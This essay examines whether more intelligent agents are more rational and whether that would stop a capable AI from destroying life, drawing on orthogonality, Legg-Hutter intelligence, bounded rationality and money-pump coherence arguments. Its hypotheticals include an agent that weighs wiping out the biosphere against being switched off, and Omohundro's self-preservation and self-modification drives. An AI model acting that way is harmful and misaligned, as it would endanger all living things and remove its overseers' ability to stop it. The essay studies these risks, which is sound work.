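# Does greater intelligence bring rationality, and would that stop a capable AI from destroying biological life?

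## The argument and its premises

Some people who think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) expect a very capable machine to leave living things alone, even if nobody forces it to. They argue that wiping out life on Earth would be irrational, and that rationality grows with intelligence. A machine much more intelligent than any human would therefore also be much more rational, and would recognize that it shouldn't do this. They are responding to a common worry among AI safety researchers that a machine able to outwit people might pursue some goal at the expense of all living things.

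Written out in steps, it runs:

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more instrumentally rational it is.
2. Destroying biological life would be irrational.
3. So a highly intelligent agent would not destroy biological life.

An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal or a machine. This report calls step 1 the coupling claim, because it links rationality to intelligence, and step 2 the irrationality claim. The "destruction of biology" means the loss of all or most living things on Earth, including humans, so it is a larger event than human extinction. Much of the writing on the subject is about humans alone, and an argument that a machine would spare people does not automatically show that it would spare other living things.

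### The terms

A loose working definition of intelligence is the ability to learn, adapt and solve problems in many kinds of situations. A newcomer who works out a city's bus network in an afternoon shows some of this ability.

Rationality can be epistemic or instrumental. Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs that fit the evidence. Someone who sees wet umbrellas coming through the door, for example, concludes that it is raining, even though the forecast was for sun. Instrumental rationality is choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given what one believes. Someone who thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. A person can have one without the other. A man who carries an umbrella through a dry day because he believed a bad forecast has made a sensible choice based on a false belief. *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, an introductory essay on the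 science of reasoning, ties epistemic rationality to logic and probability theory, and instrumental rationality to decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. It gives instrumental rationality some priority, on the ground that the point of having true beliefs is to get what one wants.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. If a woman who loves playing the piano saves up to buy one, playing is her final goal and saving money is an instrumental one.

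Decision theorists usually make instrumental rationality precise with expected utility: the value of each possible outcome to the agent, multiplied by its probability and summed. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where P is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, and U is how much the agent values it. The instrumentally rational agent takes the action with the highest total. A commuter who cares only about average travel time, and must choose between a bus that always takes 40 minutes and a train that takes 20 minutes nine days in ten and 90 minutes on the tenth, should take the train, which averages 27. Nothing in the formula limits what U may reward. The commuter could just as well want the longest journey, and then the same arithmetic would recommend the bus.

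### Two meanings of "irrational"

The argument depends on what "irrational" means in step 2. Destroying biological life might be irrational because it would be bad for the agent's own goals, or because it would fail a standard that doesn't depend on those goals, such as objective moral reasons or the good of the biosphere. A burglar who studies the alarm system, waits for the family's holiday and brings the right tools is very rational in pursuing his own goals, even though by an external standard he should not be doing it at all. Step 1 is about instrumental rationality, so it concerns only the agent's own goals.

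An agent might want only to compute as many digits of pi as possible. It would neither like nor dislike living things, which would matter to it only so far as they helped or hindered the calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is certain to compute 1 trillion digits if it leaves the biosphere alone. If it covers the planet with computers, killing nearly everything in the process, it has a 90 percent chance of computing 100 trillion digits and a 10 percent chance that people stop it before it computes any. The expected totals are 1 trillion digits for restraint and 90 trillion for destruction, so by its own goals the agent ought to destroy the biosphere. If the chance of success were only half of one percent, the expected total for destruction would fall to 0.5 trillion, and the agent ought to leave the biosphere alone. The agent is indifferent to life in both cases, and its choice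 changes only because the odds do. A more intelligent version of the agent would estimate those odds more accurately and, being more capable, would also tend to have better odds.

Someone who insists that the agent is irrational even when the balance favors destruction 90 to 1 must be appealing to an external standard. That standard may be a good one, and most people would agree that destroying the living world to compute digits of pi is monstrous. But then the coupling claim no longer connects with the irrationality claim, and step 3 does not follow. To reconnect them, the optimist must replace the first premise with the claim that greater intelligence brings greater obedience to the external standard. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom denies that anything guarantees this. His orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly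 any final goal.

The optimist can also keep the coupling claim unchanged and read "irrational" in step 2 as "bad for the agent's own goals". The steps then fit together, but the irrationality claim becomes a prediction about what particular agents will want and what will serve them in their circumstances. That prediction could be true of one machine and false of another.

Ordinary usage makes it easy to miss a shift between the two meanings. People who call someone intelligent are often praising their judgement as well as their problem-solving, and the idea of good judgement overlaps with that of decency. Writers on AI risk have tried to narrow the word's meaning. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's work, stresses that he means skill at fitting means to ends, not a value-laden form of rationality. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* goes further and suggests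 replacing "intelligence" with "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality", because "intelligence" carries too many connotations. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore both say that a superintelligent machine would be supremely rational but mean different things by "rational".

Even if "rational" means the same thing throughout, the argument has a gap between steps 1 and 3. The coupling claim is that rationality tends to increase with intelligence. This does not imply that a capable AI would be rational enough never to destroy biological life, just as a chess player's improving every year does not imply that they will stop losing games.

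### Who makes the argument

Andréa Morris (2025) sets out the optimistic view at length in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*. Morris is a science and technology journalist and a graduate student in interdisciplinary studies at York University. She calls the preprint speculative. She produced its second part, which contains formal notation and plans for tests, with four commercial chatbots. The word "superautotrophic" builds on "autotroph", the biological term for an organism that makes its own food, such as a tree, whereas a heterotroph has to eat other organisms.

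Morris's central claim is that every intelligent agent is instrumentally rational, and that an advanced AI freed from the competitive habits it picks up from humans would rationally prefer stability and negotiation to conquest. She expects such an AI to preserve humanity unless we threaten its existence, autonomy or ability to learn. It would do so as a precaution, because it could not tell what knowledge it might lose with us.

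Morris relies on both premises. She takes the coupling claim to be true by definition, and she calls it irrational to dismiss agents that merely look cognitively inferior. She mostly means this in the own-goals sense, that the machine would be throwing away something useful to it. Some passages are less careful. For example, she writes that no superintelligence could be instrumentally rational and yet indifferent to a valid reason for diplomatic negotiation, just as even a superintelligence cannot make 2 + 2 equal 5. The comparison is weak because anyone who can follow a proof in arithmetic must accept it, whatever they want, while a reason to negotiate motivates an agent only if negotiation would serve one of its goals. The pi-computing agent accepts every theorem of arithmetic and still has no use for a treaty unless the treaty helps it compute more digits.

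Morris's conclusion is also more guarded than step 3. She expects the machine to fight if threatened, and she allows that a single-minded maker of paperclips is still theoretically possible. She says humans must keep showing that they support the machine's development, because otherwise it would have "no rational basis for peaceful alignment with humanity". If so, the machine's incentive for peace depends on human conduct as well as on its intelligence.

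Among well-known sceptics of AI catastrophe, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker comes closest to saying that a truly smart machine would not do something so stupid. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he considers machines that flood a town to maintain a reservoir's water level, or turn human bodies into paper clips because someone asked for paper clips. He thinks these scenarios refute themselves, because they require a machine clever enough to transmute elements yet "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker holds that intelligence includes the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and to understand what a speaker means in context. He says that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "grab the waiter" by lifting the head waiter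 over its head.

Another point in the same extract weakens the argument. Pinker insists that goals are separate from intelligence and that being smart is different from wanting something. He seems right to use this to reject the idea that a clever machine must crave power. But if intelligence brings no goals with it, it doesn't bring concern for life either. An agent with only one goal has no conflicting goals to balance, and an agent with several will protect the townspeople through its skill at balancing them only if the townspeople's survival is one of those goals.

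A year later, Pinker (2019) granted much of this in a reply to critics, *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that a machine designed only to make paperclips, with no allowance for people's wish not to become paperclips, might do terrible damage, which is why nobody would ever build one. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues similarly in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, an exchange with other scientists about whether machines would acquire dangerous subgoals such as self-preservation. He says the danger would matter only in a fantasy world where people could design superintelligent machines and would then give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

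These replies rely on the designers' good sense, and they need separate treatment from the argument in steps 1 to 3 because they could succeed or fail whether or not the coupling claim is true. Careful engineers might build safe machines that reason badly, or engineers might give a highly rational machine a goal they had not thought through.

### Deliberate destruction, side effects and mistakes

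An agent might destroy biology in three ways, and the appeal to rationality has very different force against each.

An agent that destroys life deliberately may want to do so for its own sake, in which case greater instrumental rationality only makes it better at doing it. More plausibly, it wants something else and regards living things as an obstacle, as the pi-computing agent might if it expected people to switch it off. In that case, an agent that reasons well may hold back, because attacking takes resources and may fail. Whether this is enough to deter it depends on how strong it is and what it stands to gain. Pinker's remark that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, and not from intelligence as such, is a reason to doubt that a machine would have a motive to destroy life, but it does not show that acting on that motive would be irrational.

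When destruction is a side effect, the agent foresees the loss and goes ahead because it wants something else more. A driver on a summer evening knows that her windscreen will kill insects and drives anyway, without ill will or error. If the reservoir machine cares only about the water level, it is in the same position. A more intelligent version would predict the flood in more detail, but the prediction would give it no reason to stop. The appeal to rationality is weakest here because it works only if the loss of life would damage something the agent already values.

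Destruction can also happen by mistake, when an agent has a false belief or plans badly and causes a loss that goes against its own goals. For example, a gardener might treat a pond for weed and kill the fish he meant to keep. Better reasoning is the remedy for such mistakes, so if the coupling claim is true, more intelligent agents should make fewer of them on tasks of the same difficulty.

Side effects and mistakes are easy to confuse. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker contrasts machines on a quest for domination with machines that subjugate us "by accident" while single-mindedly seeking a goal we gave them. "By accident" could mean either a side effect or a mistake. His charge of imbecility is fair to a machine whose final goal is to do what its designers intended, because it fails at that goal when it floods the town. But if the designers meant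 to give it that goal and instead gave it the goal of maintaining a water level, the mistake is theirs. The machine may understand perfectly well what they intended, much as a burglar understands that a family would prefer to keep its silver.

The scale of a machine's actions also matters. If harm grows in proportion to reach, a machine that errs half as often as a person, but whose actions reach ten times as far, will do five times the expected damage.

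## Is rationality part of what intelligence means?

Whether a more intelligent machine would choose better depends partly on what "intelligent" means. Some definitions of intelligence are largely about choosing well, so they make the claim that intelligence brings rationality true by definition. Others list abilities such as memory, learning and abstract thought, and an agent could have plenty of these and still choose badly. No definition is generally accepted. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70.

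### Definitions by success and definitions by ability

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten psychologists' definitions and then settled on their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This is close to instrumental rationality, with the added requirement that it work across many environments.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and coauthor of a leading AI textbook, also defines intelligence by success. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), he calls it "the ability to act successfully", which he explains as choosing actions likely to achieve one's objectives. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he measures a machine's intelligence by how far its actions "can be expected to achieve its objectives". Because this definition depends on expected rather than actual success, someone who puts their savings into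 lottery tickets hasn't acted intelligently, even if they win.

Bostrom, who proposed the orthogonality thesis, defines intelligence more loosely as "something like instrumental rationality", meaning "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Although this definition includes rationality, he adds that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain.

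Other definitions describe intelligence as a collection of abilities. Legg and Hutter quote a statement signed by 52 experts, which lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly from experience. They see no conflict with their own definition, because they regard intelligence as the effect of such abilities and don't specify which ones an agent needs. But the difference matters for the coupling claim. An agent that has all the listed abilities and uses them badly is not very intelligent if intelligence is their effect, but it is very intelligent and somewhat irrational if intelligence is the abilities themselves.

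Some definitions make rationality only one part of intelligence. The psychologist David Wechsler, whose tests are still widely used, included the ability to "think rationally" alongside acting purposefully and dealing effectively with one's surroundings. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) proposes three nested levels of intelligence. The lowest is acting rationally in the here and now, the next adds learning over a lifetime, and the highest adds language, self-awareness and social life.

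Morris treats every intelligent agent as instrumentally rational, but her working definition of intelligence is of the collection type. She identifies intelligence by behaviors that include sensing, learning, memory, goal-setting, problem-solving, cooperation and self-preservation, and she credits trees, slime molds and economies with all of these. Goal-setting and problem-solving come close to instrumental rationality, but an agent can set goals and solve problems without choosing the action that serves its goals best. The coupling claim therefore doesn't follow from her definition, and she would need to argue for it separately.

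### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula. In their model, an agent acts in an environment, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. A chess environment might show the agent the board and pay a reward only for checkmate. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

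where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, or more exactly a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. The rule may involve chance.
- μ is one environment, which is a rule for what observations and rewards follow the agent's actions. It may involve chance too.
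- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It always lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

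The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, so an agent scores well mainly by doing well in simple environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in countless simpler ones. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward.

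Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore say that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. But the formula still builds rationality into intelligence. Reward stands for the agent's goal, so in any environment the agent that chooses better by that goal has the higher V. The coupling claim is therefore true of the total score.

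### How a high score allows a disaster

However, the coupling claim need not hold in any particular environment. An environment with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of 2^−20, or 1 in 1,048,576, so an agent that fails there completely loses less than one millionth of a point. An agent gains about ten times that much by doing one percentage point better in a 10-bit environment. With that advantage, an agent that scores nothing in the 20-bit environment can still outscore a rival that does perfectly there, if the two are equal everywhere else.

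Twenty bits is less than it takes to store three typed letters. A program describing the Earth and its living things would presumably be vastly longer, so a failure in that one environment would barely change the score.

A defender of the measure could reply that failures are rarely confined to one environment. An agent that ruins a planet through carelessness is probably careless in simpler environments too, which would lower its score in all of them. This seems right for general weaknesses, but it is less convincing for a lapse that occurs only in an unusual combination of circumstances.

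Rarity has a similar effect within a single environment, because V is an average and a total loss hardly lowers it if the loss is rare enough. An agent that would otherwise collect the full reward of 1, but runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of an irreversible mistake that leaves it with nothing, still has an expected reward of 0.999.

The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A measure that gave more weight to complex environments would penalize a failure on Earth more heavily. But any measure that adds up performance across many environments lets success in some make up for failure in others.

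Legg and Hutter also describe a case in which the intelligent choice is fatal. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Saying yes wins the note, and saying no loses it. After a few rounds, an intelligent player says yes every time. But the player cannot know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in the 13th round. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no in that round and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions one would expect to succeed, given what one knows, rather than succeeding every time.

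So a perfectly rational agent could still destroy something it wanted to keep, if it had no evidence of the danger. More intelligence helps an agent draw the right conclusions from the evidence it has. It can also help the agent decide when to look for more evidence before acting, but not if it has no reason to look, as in the 13th round.

### Predicting well and choosing badly

Definitions by ability allow for another kind of failure, in which an agent has all the relevant knowledge but misuses it. Suppose a light turns red or green at random, and is red 80 percent of the time. An agent knows this and has to guess each color in advance. If it always guesses red, it is right 80 percent of the time. If it instead matches the frequencies, guessing red on 80 percent of trials and green on 20 percent, it is right only 68 percent of the time, because guess and light are both red in 0.8 × 0.8 =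 64 percent of trials and both green in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent.

The agent that matches the frequencies has no false beliefs about the light, so its epistemic rationality is faultless on this point. It could write down the exact probabilities and pass any test of its ability to predict. But because of how it chooses, it makes 12 fewer correct guesses in every hundred than it could have.

Legg and Hutter use a similar game to explain their model. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed. One head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. The best strategy is to guess one every time, which is right in 50 percent of rounds. A player who guessed each number as often as it comes up would be right in only 37.5 percent.

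Matching is sometimes a good strategy. An agent trying to produce a sequence that looks like the light's would do well to say "red" 80 percent of the time. We can call the matching agent irrational only if we know that it wants to guess correctly as often as possible. Its excellent predictions alone wouldn't show whether it would choose well, because choosing well also requires using those predictions to pursue its goal.

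### The dilemma for the coupling claim

The optimist can include rationality in the definition of intelligence or leave it out. Including it makes the coupling claim true by definition, much as it is true by definition that no seaworthy ship leaks badly. But we would still have to examine a particular AI to find out whether it is rational, just as a harbor master has to inspect a ship's hull to find out whether the ship is seaworthy.

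Similarly, suppose a machine can write software, design organisms and win arguments far better than any person, but occasionally wrecks its own plans. If the definition of intelligence includes rationality, those lapses count against the machine's intelligence, and someone might say it isn't truly superintelligent. It would still be just as dangerous, because the safety of living things depends on how powerful the machine is and how it will act, and we can't learn either from a definition.

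If rationality is not part of the definition of intelligence, the coupling claim is a substantial one. It is the claim that an agent makes better choices as abilities such as learning, memory and abstract reasoning improve. This is plausible, because an agent that predicts better has better information to act on, and one that plans better can compare more courses of action. But the example of the light shows that good predictions alone are not enough, so the claim needs evidence. That evidence might come from observing people, animals and machines, or from an argument that agents with inconsistent preferences lose out and so face pressure to change.

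Evidence from people doesn't automatically apply to AI, because a correlation found in human minds might not hold in machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, observes that the philosopher David Chalmers relies on a similar idea when discussing whether machine intelligence could grow explosively. Chalmers avoids defining intelligence and assumes only that it exists and that many cognitive capacities are correlated with it. But Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could consist only of algorithms for answering common IQ questions. It might get a respectable score and be almost useless at anything else.

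Russell goes further and argues that no single scale of intelligence fits AI systems. He writes that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. If he is right, "the more intelligent an agent is" has no clear meaning for such systems unless we specify which abilities have improved. Better memory may not improve an agent's choices if its weakness is in planning.

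The optimist cannot validly use both definitions in the same argument. Inferring from a machine's impressive abilities that it is intelligent, and then from the definition that it is rational, uses "intelligent" in two different senses.

### Rationality within limits

So far "rational" has meant choosing the best action, but real agents can't always work out which action that is. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, introduced the term "bounded rationality" for choosing well within limits of time, information and computing power. He wanted to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" of economic theory with an agent whose mental powers were realistic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. A standard of rationality for computers must allow for these limits too. Russell remarks that "We can't even maximize utility on a chessboard", which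 is a tiny, fully visible world with known rules.

Time is often the tightest limit. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, gives the example of deciding whether to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car. Even the right decision is worth little if it takes more than a few seconds.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian propose a standard that a real machine can meet. A given computer has finite speed and memory, so it can run only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them does at least as well as any other in a given range of environments. A machine running such a program is "bounded optimal". Designers may well prefer this kind of standard, since *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey of research on irrational behavior in machines, notes that they seldom aim for perfect rationality.

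A bounded-optimal machine still makes mistakes. Its program does best on average, but to stay within its limits it has to take shortcuts that sometimes go wrong. Russell says many researchers now explain human errors this way, as the expected result of a well-designed program running on limited hardware. Ideally a machine would think hardest about the decisions where more thought helps most, but it has to judge which ones those are before it has done the thinking, so it may not look closely at a plan with a hidden danger.

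Bounded rationality can also differ from intelligence as Legg and Hutter measure it, because they deliberately leave resources out of their definition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. This seems right, but it means that a huge computer running a wasteful program could outscore a small one running the best program it can hold, even though the huge computer would be further from the best it could do.

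Problems may also get harder faster than ability grows. Suppose each step of a plan offers ten options. There are then 10 one-step plans, 100 two-step plans and a billion nine-step plans. A machine that can check a billion plans can be sure of finding the best one up to nine steps ahead. A machine a thousand times faster can do the same for only twelve steps. If people then give it twenty-step problems, it can check only one plan in 100 million. Good programs rarely do this badly because they ignore most of the hopeless options, but they use shortcuts to do it.

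Errors can add up in the same way. If a task fails when any step goes wrong, a machine that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 50-step task about 61 percent of the time. A machine that makes a tenth as many errors per step, but takes on 1,000-step tasks, will complete them only about 37 percent of the time. Checking its work would help only with errors it can still undo when it finds them.

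## Would a capable agent be pushed towards coherence?

Even if intelligence doesn't include rationality by definition, capable agents might become rational because irrationality is wasteful. An agent whose preferences conflict wastes money, energy or time it could have used for its goals. The agent or its makers might notice the waste and stop it, or less wasteful rivals might replace the agent. These arguments are about coherence, meaning how closely an agent's choices fit one stable set of preferences.

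### Money pumps

An agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in each case strongly enough to pay 1 to swap for the one it prefers. If it starts with A and 100 in cash, a dealer can offer it C in exchange for A plus 1, then B for C plus 1, then A for B plus 1. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers the new item to the one it has. It ends up with A again but only 97 in cash, and the dealer can repeat the sequence, which philosophers call a money pump, until the money runs out.

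An agent with circular preferences can waste resources even if no one trades with it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could drive from city to city forever, using up time and fuel, and never be better off.

### The four axioms

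Circular preferences are only one kind of incoherence. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a fuller account in the form of four conditions, or axioms. The axioms concern lotteries, a lottery being any set of outcomes with a probability for each. In plain words, they are:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
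- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when someone mixes the same third lottery into both. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it would give up a certain Y for a gamble between X and Z if the risk of Z were small enough, and would keep Y if the risk were large enough.

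Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent can have these preferences without calculating expected utilities.

The proof builds these numbers from the agent's own preferences. Suppose a traveler would rather spend the weekend in Rome than at home, and rather be at home than in hospital. We give Rome a utility of 1 and hospital a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between staying at home and a gamble with a 95 percent chance of Rome and a 5 percent chance of hospital, then home has a utility of 0.95. Continuity guarantees that some probability makes her indifferent. Independence lets us replace home with that gamble in any larger lottery without changing her preferences. Every lottery then reduces to a gamble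 between Rome and hospital, and she prefers the one with the highest chance of Rome.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that this theorem doesn't mention loss or exploitation. It shows what follows from the axioms, but not that violating them leaves an agent worse off. Showing that requires a further argument. The most thorough attempt is in *Money-Pump Arguments*, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022). He tries to show that rationality requires each axiom, and believes he has compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence.

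He makes a weaker claim about continuity. An agent that violates it might pay as much to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of some outcome as to avoid a 10 percent risk of it. This seems extravagant, but each payment removes a risk, so the agent doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. An agent that refused to run even a tiny risk to the biosphere for the sake of its other goals would violate continuity in this way, and a money pump would give it no reason to change.

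### Why an agent might repair itself

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and to represent their goals as utility functions, unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. He reasons that if a machine can rewrite its own software, an improvement made today benefits every later action. A circular preference wastes resources by the machine's own standards, so removing it is one such improvement.

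Suppose the flaw wastes 3 units of the machine's resources a day and rewriting the faulty part uses 500 (both figures are invented). The machine would recover the 500 units in 167 days, so if it expects to run for years, it should make the repair. If the flaw wastes 3 units only once a year, recovering them would take 167 years.

Markets and natural selection also remove irrational behavior, but Omohundro notes that they act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. A machine examining its own design could look for every possible weakness, and would have an incentive to remove each one unless the fix took too many resources. He expects such a machine to end up as something like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he calls rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for machines that improve themselves.

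An agent could be pushed towards coherence even if it doesn't modify itself. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) describes three ways that losses from incoherence could lead to more coherent agents: the agent might reform itself, its makers or the process that selects it might favor coherence, or coherent agents might outcompete it. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. Even if the program never notices, the owner has a reason to correct or replace it.

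Training could work in the same way. Developers keep the versions of a system that perform better, and a version that wastes its resources going in circles will perform worse. So there is some theoretical support for the coupling claim. How strong that support is depends on whether incoherence puts an agent at a disadvantage, and whether removing the incoherence is the easiest way to avoid that disadvantage.

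### Looking ahead

The agent in the first example loses money partly because it is shortsighted. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on a discussion forum, objects that the agent treats each choice as if it were the last, when it could look at the whole sequence of offers before accepting any.

Suppose the agent knows about all three offers in advance, and knows that the dealer will leave as soon as it refuses one. It can then reason backwards. If it reached the third offer holding B, it would pay to get A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A, while refusing would leave it with C. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse. This means it can accept the first offer, swap A for C, and stop. It has then paid 1 for something it prefers, and its preferences are still circular.

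A cleverer dealer can still exploit it. Suppose the agent holds A and the dealer announces three offers. On Monday the agent can pay 1 to make the dealer go away for good. If it doesn't, it can swap A for B for free on Tuesday, which ends the dealing. If it refuses that too, it can swap A for C for free on Wednesday.

On Wednesday the agent would take C, because it prefers C to A. On Tuesday it would foresee this and take B, because it prefers B to C. On Monday, therefore, it expects to end up with B. It would rather have A and 1 less in cash, so it pays. Looking ahead has led it to pay for A, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

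The agent could escape by deciding on Monday to refuse every offer and sticking to that decision. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against it. But on Wednesday the agent would have to keep A when it could have C for free, even though it prefers C. Engineers could presumably build a machine that keeps to its plans whether or not doing so is rational. Such a machine would have less need to change its preferences, because keeping to its plans would already protect it.

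### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may not prefer either, even if one comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because someone indifferent between two things will choose whichever one comes with an extra dollar. An agent with even one preferential gap violates the completeness axiom, so no utility function represents its preferences.

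Such gaps seem common. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, say they are everywhere in ordinary life and argue that decision theory should allow for them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly objects that representing a person's values with a utility function ignores the possibility that some of them can't be compared.

There is a money pump for gaps too. An agent with the egg might swap it for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. It might then swap the album back for the egg, even if this costs a dollar, since it still has no preference between the two at that price. It ends up with the egg and a dollar less, but its preferences don't require it to make both swaps. To avoid the loss, Thornley proposes the rule that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the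 egg, the agent would refuse the egg minus a dollar, which it doesn't prefer to the album anyway. Thornley argues that an agent following this rule is safe from every money pump for completeness. The rule also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that they contain no circles and that it knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from them.

This also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley finds the same oversight in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), in which Omohundro tried to show that an agent without exploitable weaknesses must maximize expected utility.

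A commenter on Thornley's essay proved a small theorem about an agent that has a price for switching between any two possible worlds. If no dealer can make money by leading the agent through a cycle of switches, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that ruling out circular preferences is much less than showing that an agent maximizes expected utility. The commenter also acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every switch assumes completeness.

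Thornley seems right that money pumps don't show that capable machines will maximize expected utility. But his argument is weaker against the coupling claim. The agent with the egg never throws a dollar away, so it serves its goals as well as it can, given that some of them can't be ranked against each other. A defender of the claim can therefore stop requiring a complete utility function and say only that more capable agents make fewer choices that leave them worse off by their own standards.

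### When nobody is exploiting the weakness

That weaker claim still depends on incoherence harming the agent in practice, and often it may not. To run a money pump, a dealer must know the agent's preferences, control the items it wants, and want to exploit the agent. A dealer in that position might find it easier to lie about what is for sale. An agent with perfectly coherent preferences can still believe the lie, so coherence offers only limited protection from other people.

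Some successful organizations are incoherent. Suppose three company directors are choosing a site for a factory. Ana ranks the harbor first, the hill second and the valley third. Ben ranks the hill first, the valley second and the harbor third. Cleo ranks the valley first, the harbor second and the hill third. By two votes to one, the board prefers the harbor to the hill, the hill to the valley, and the valley to the harbor, so its preferences form a circle. Many company boards decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, so presumably these circles cause little trouble, or voting has benefits that outweigh it.

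Becoming coherent also takes effort. An agent that wants consistent preferences among just 1,000 outcomes has 499,500 pairs to compare, not counting gambles. Developers could instead put that effort into improving the agent's forecasting, which might prevent more losses.

An agent may even see fixing its preferences as a loss. The agent with circular preferences could replace its preference for C over A with a preference for A over C. Its future self would then pay to swap C for A, which its present self regards as paying for the worse item. The change may still be worth making, because the circle could keep costing the agent money. But an agent that is rarely offered trades around the circle may reasonably leave its preferences alone.

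A defender can reply that waste doesn't require an exploiter, as the driver in Omohundro's example shows. The pressure towards coherence would then be strongest in situations that an agent often meets and where mistakes do it serious harm. This is more plausible than the claim that a capable agent will have no weaknesses, but it is less reassuring about the destruction of biology, which could happen only once. Training and competition correct mistakes that agents survive and repeat, so they would not directly correct that one. Only a machine that searched its own design for weaknesses, as Omohundro expects, might find the flaw beforehand, and only if it understood itself well enough to recognize it.

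### Does coherence rule anything out?

Another objection is that coherence is too easy to achieve, because almost any behavior maximizes some utility function. Grace discusses a version by the AI researcher Rohin Shah. A creature that only twitches on the ground maximizes expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to making exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then home has not fallen for an airline's money pump, because they may have wanted a few days in Paris. If every sequence of actions is coherent by some standard, knowing that a machine is coherent doesn't help us predict what it will do.

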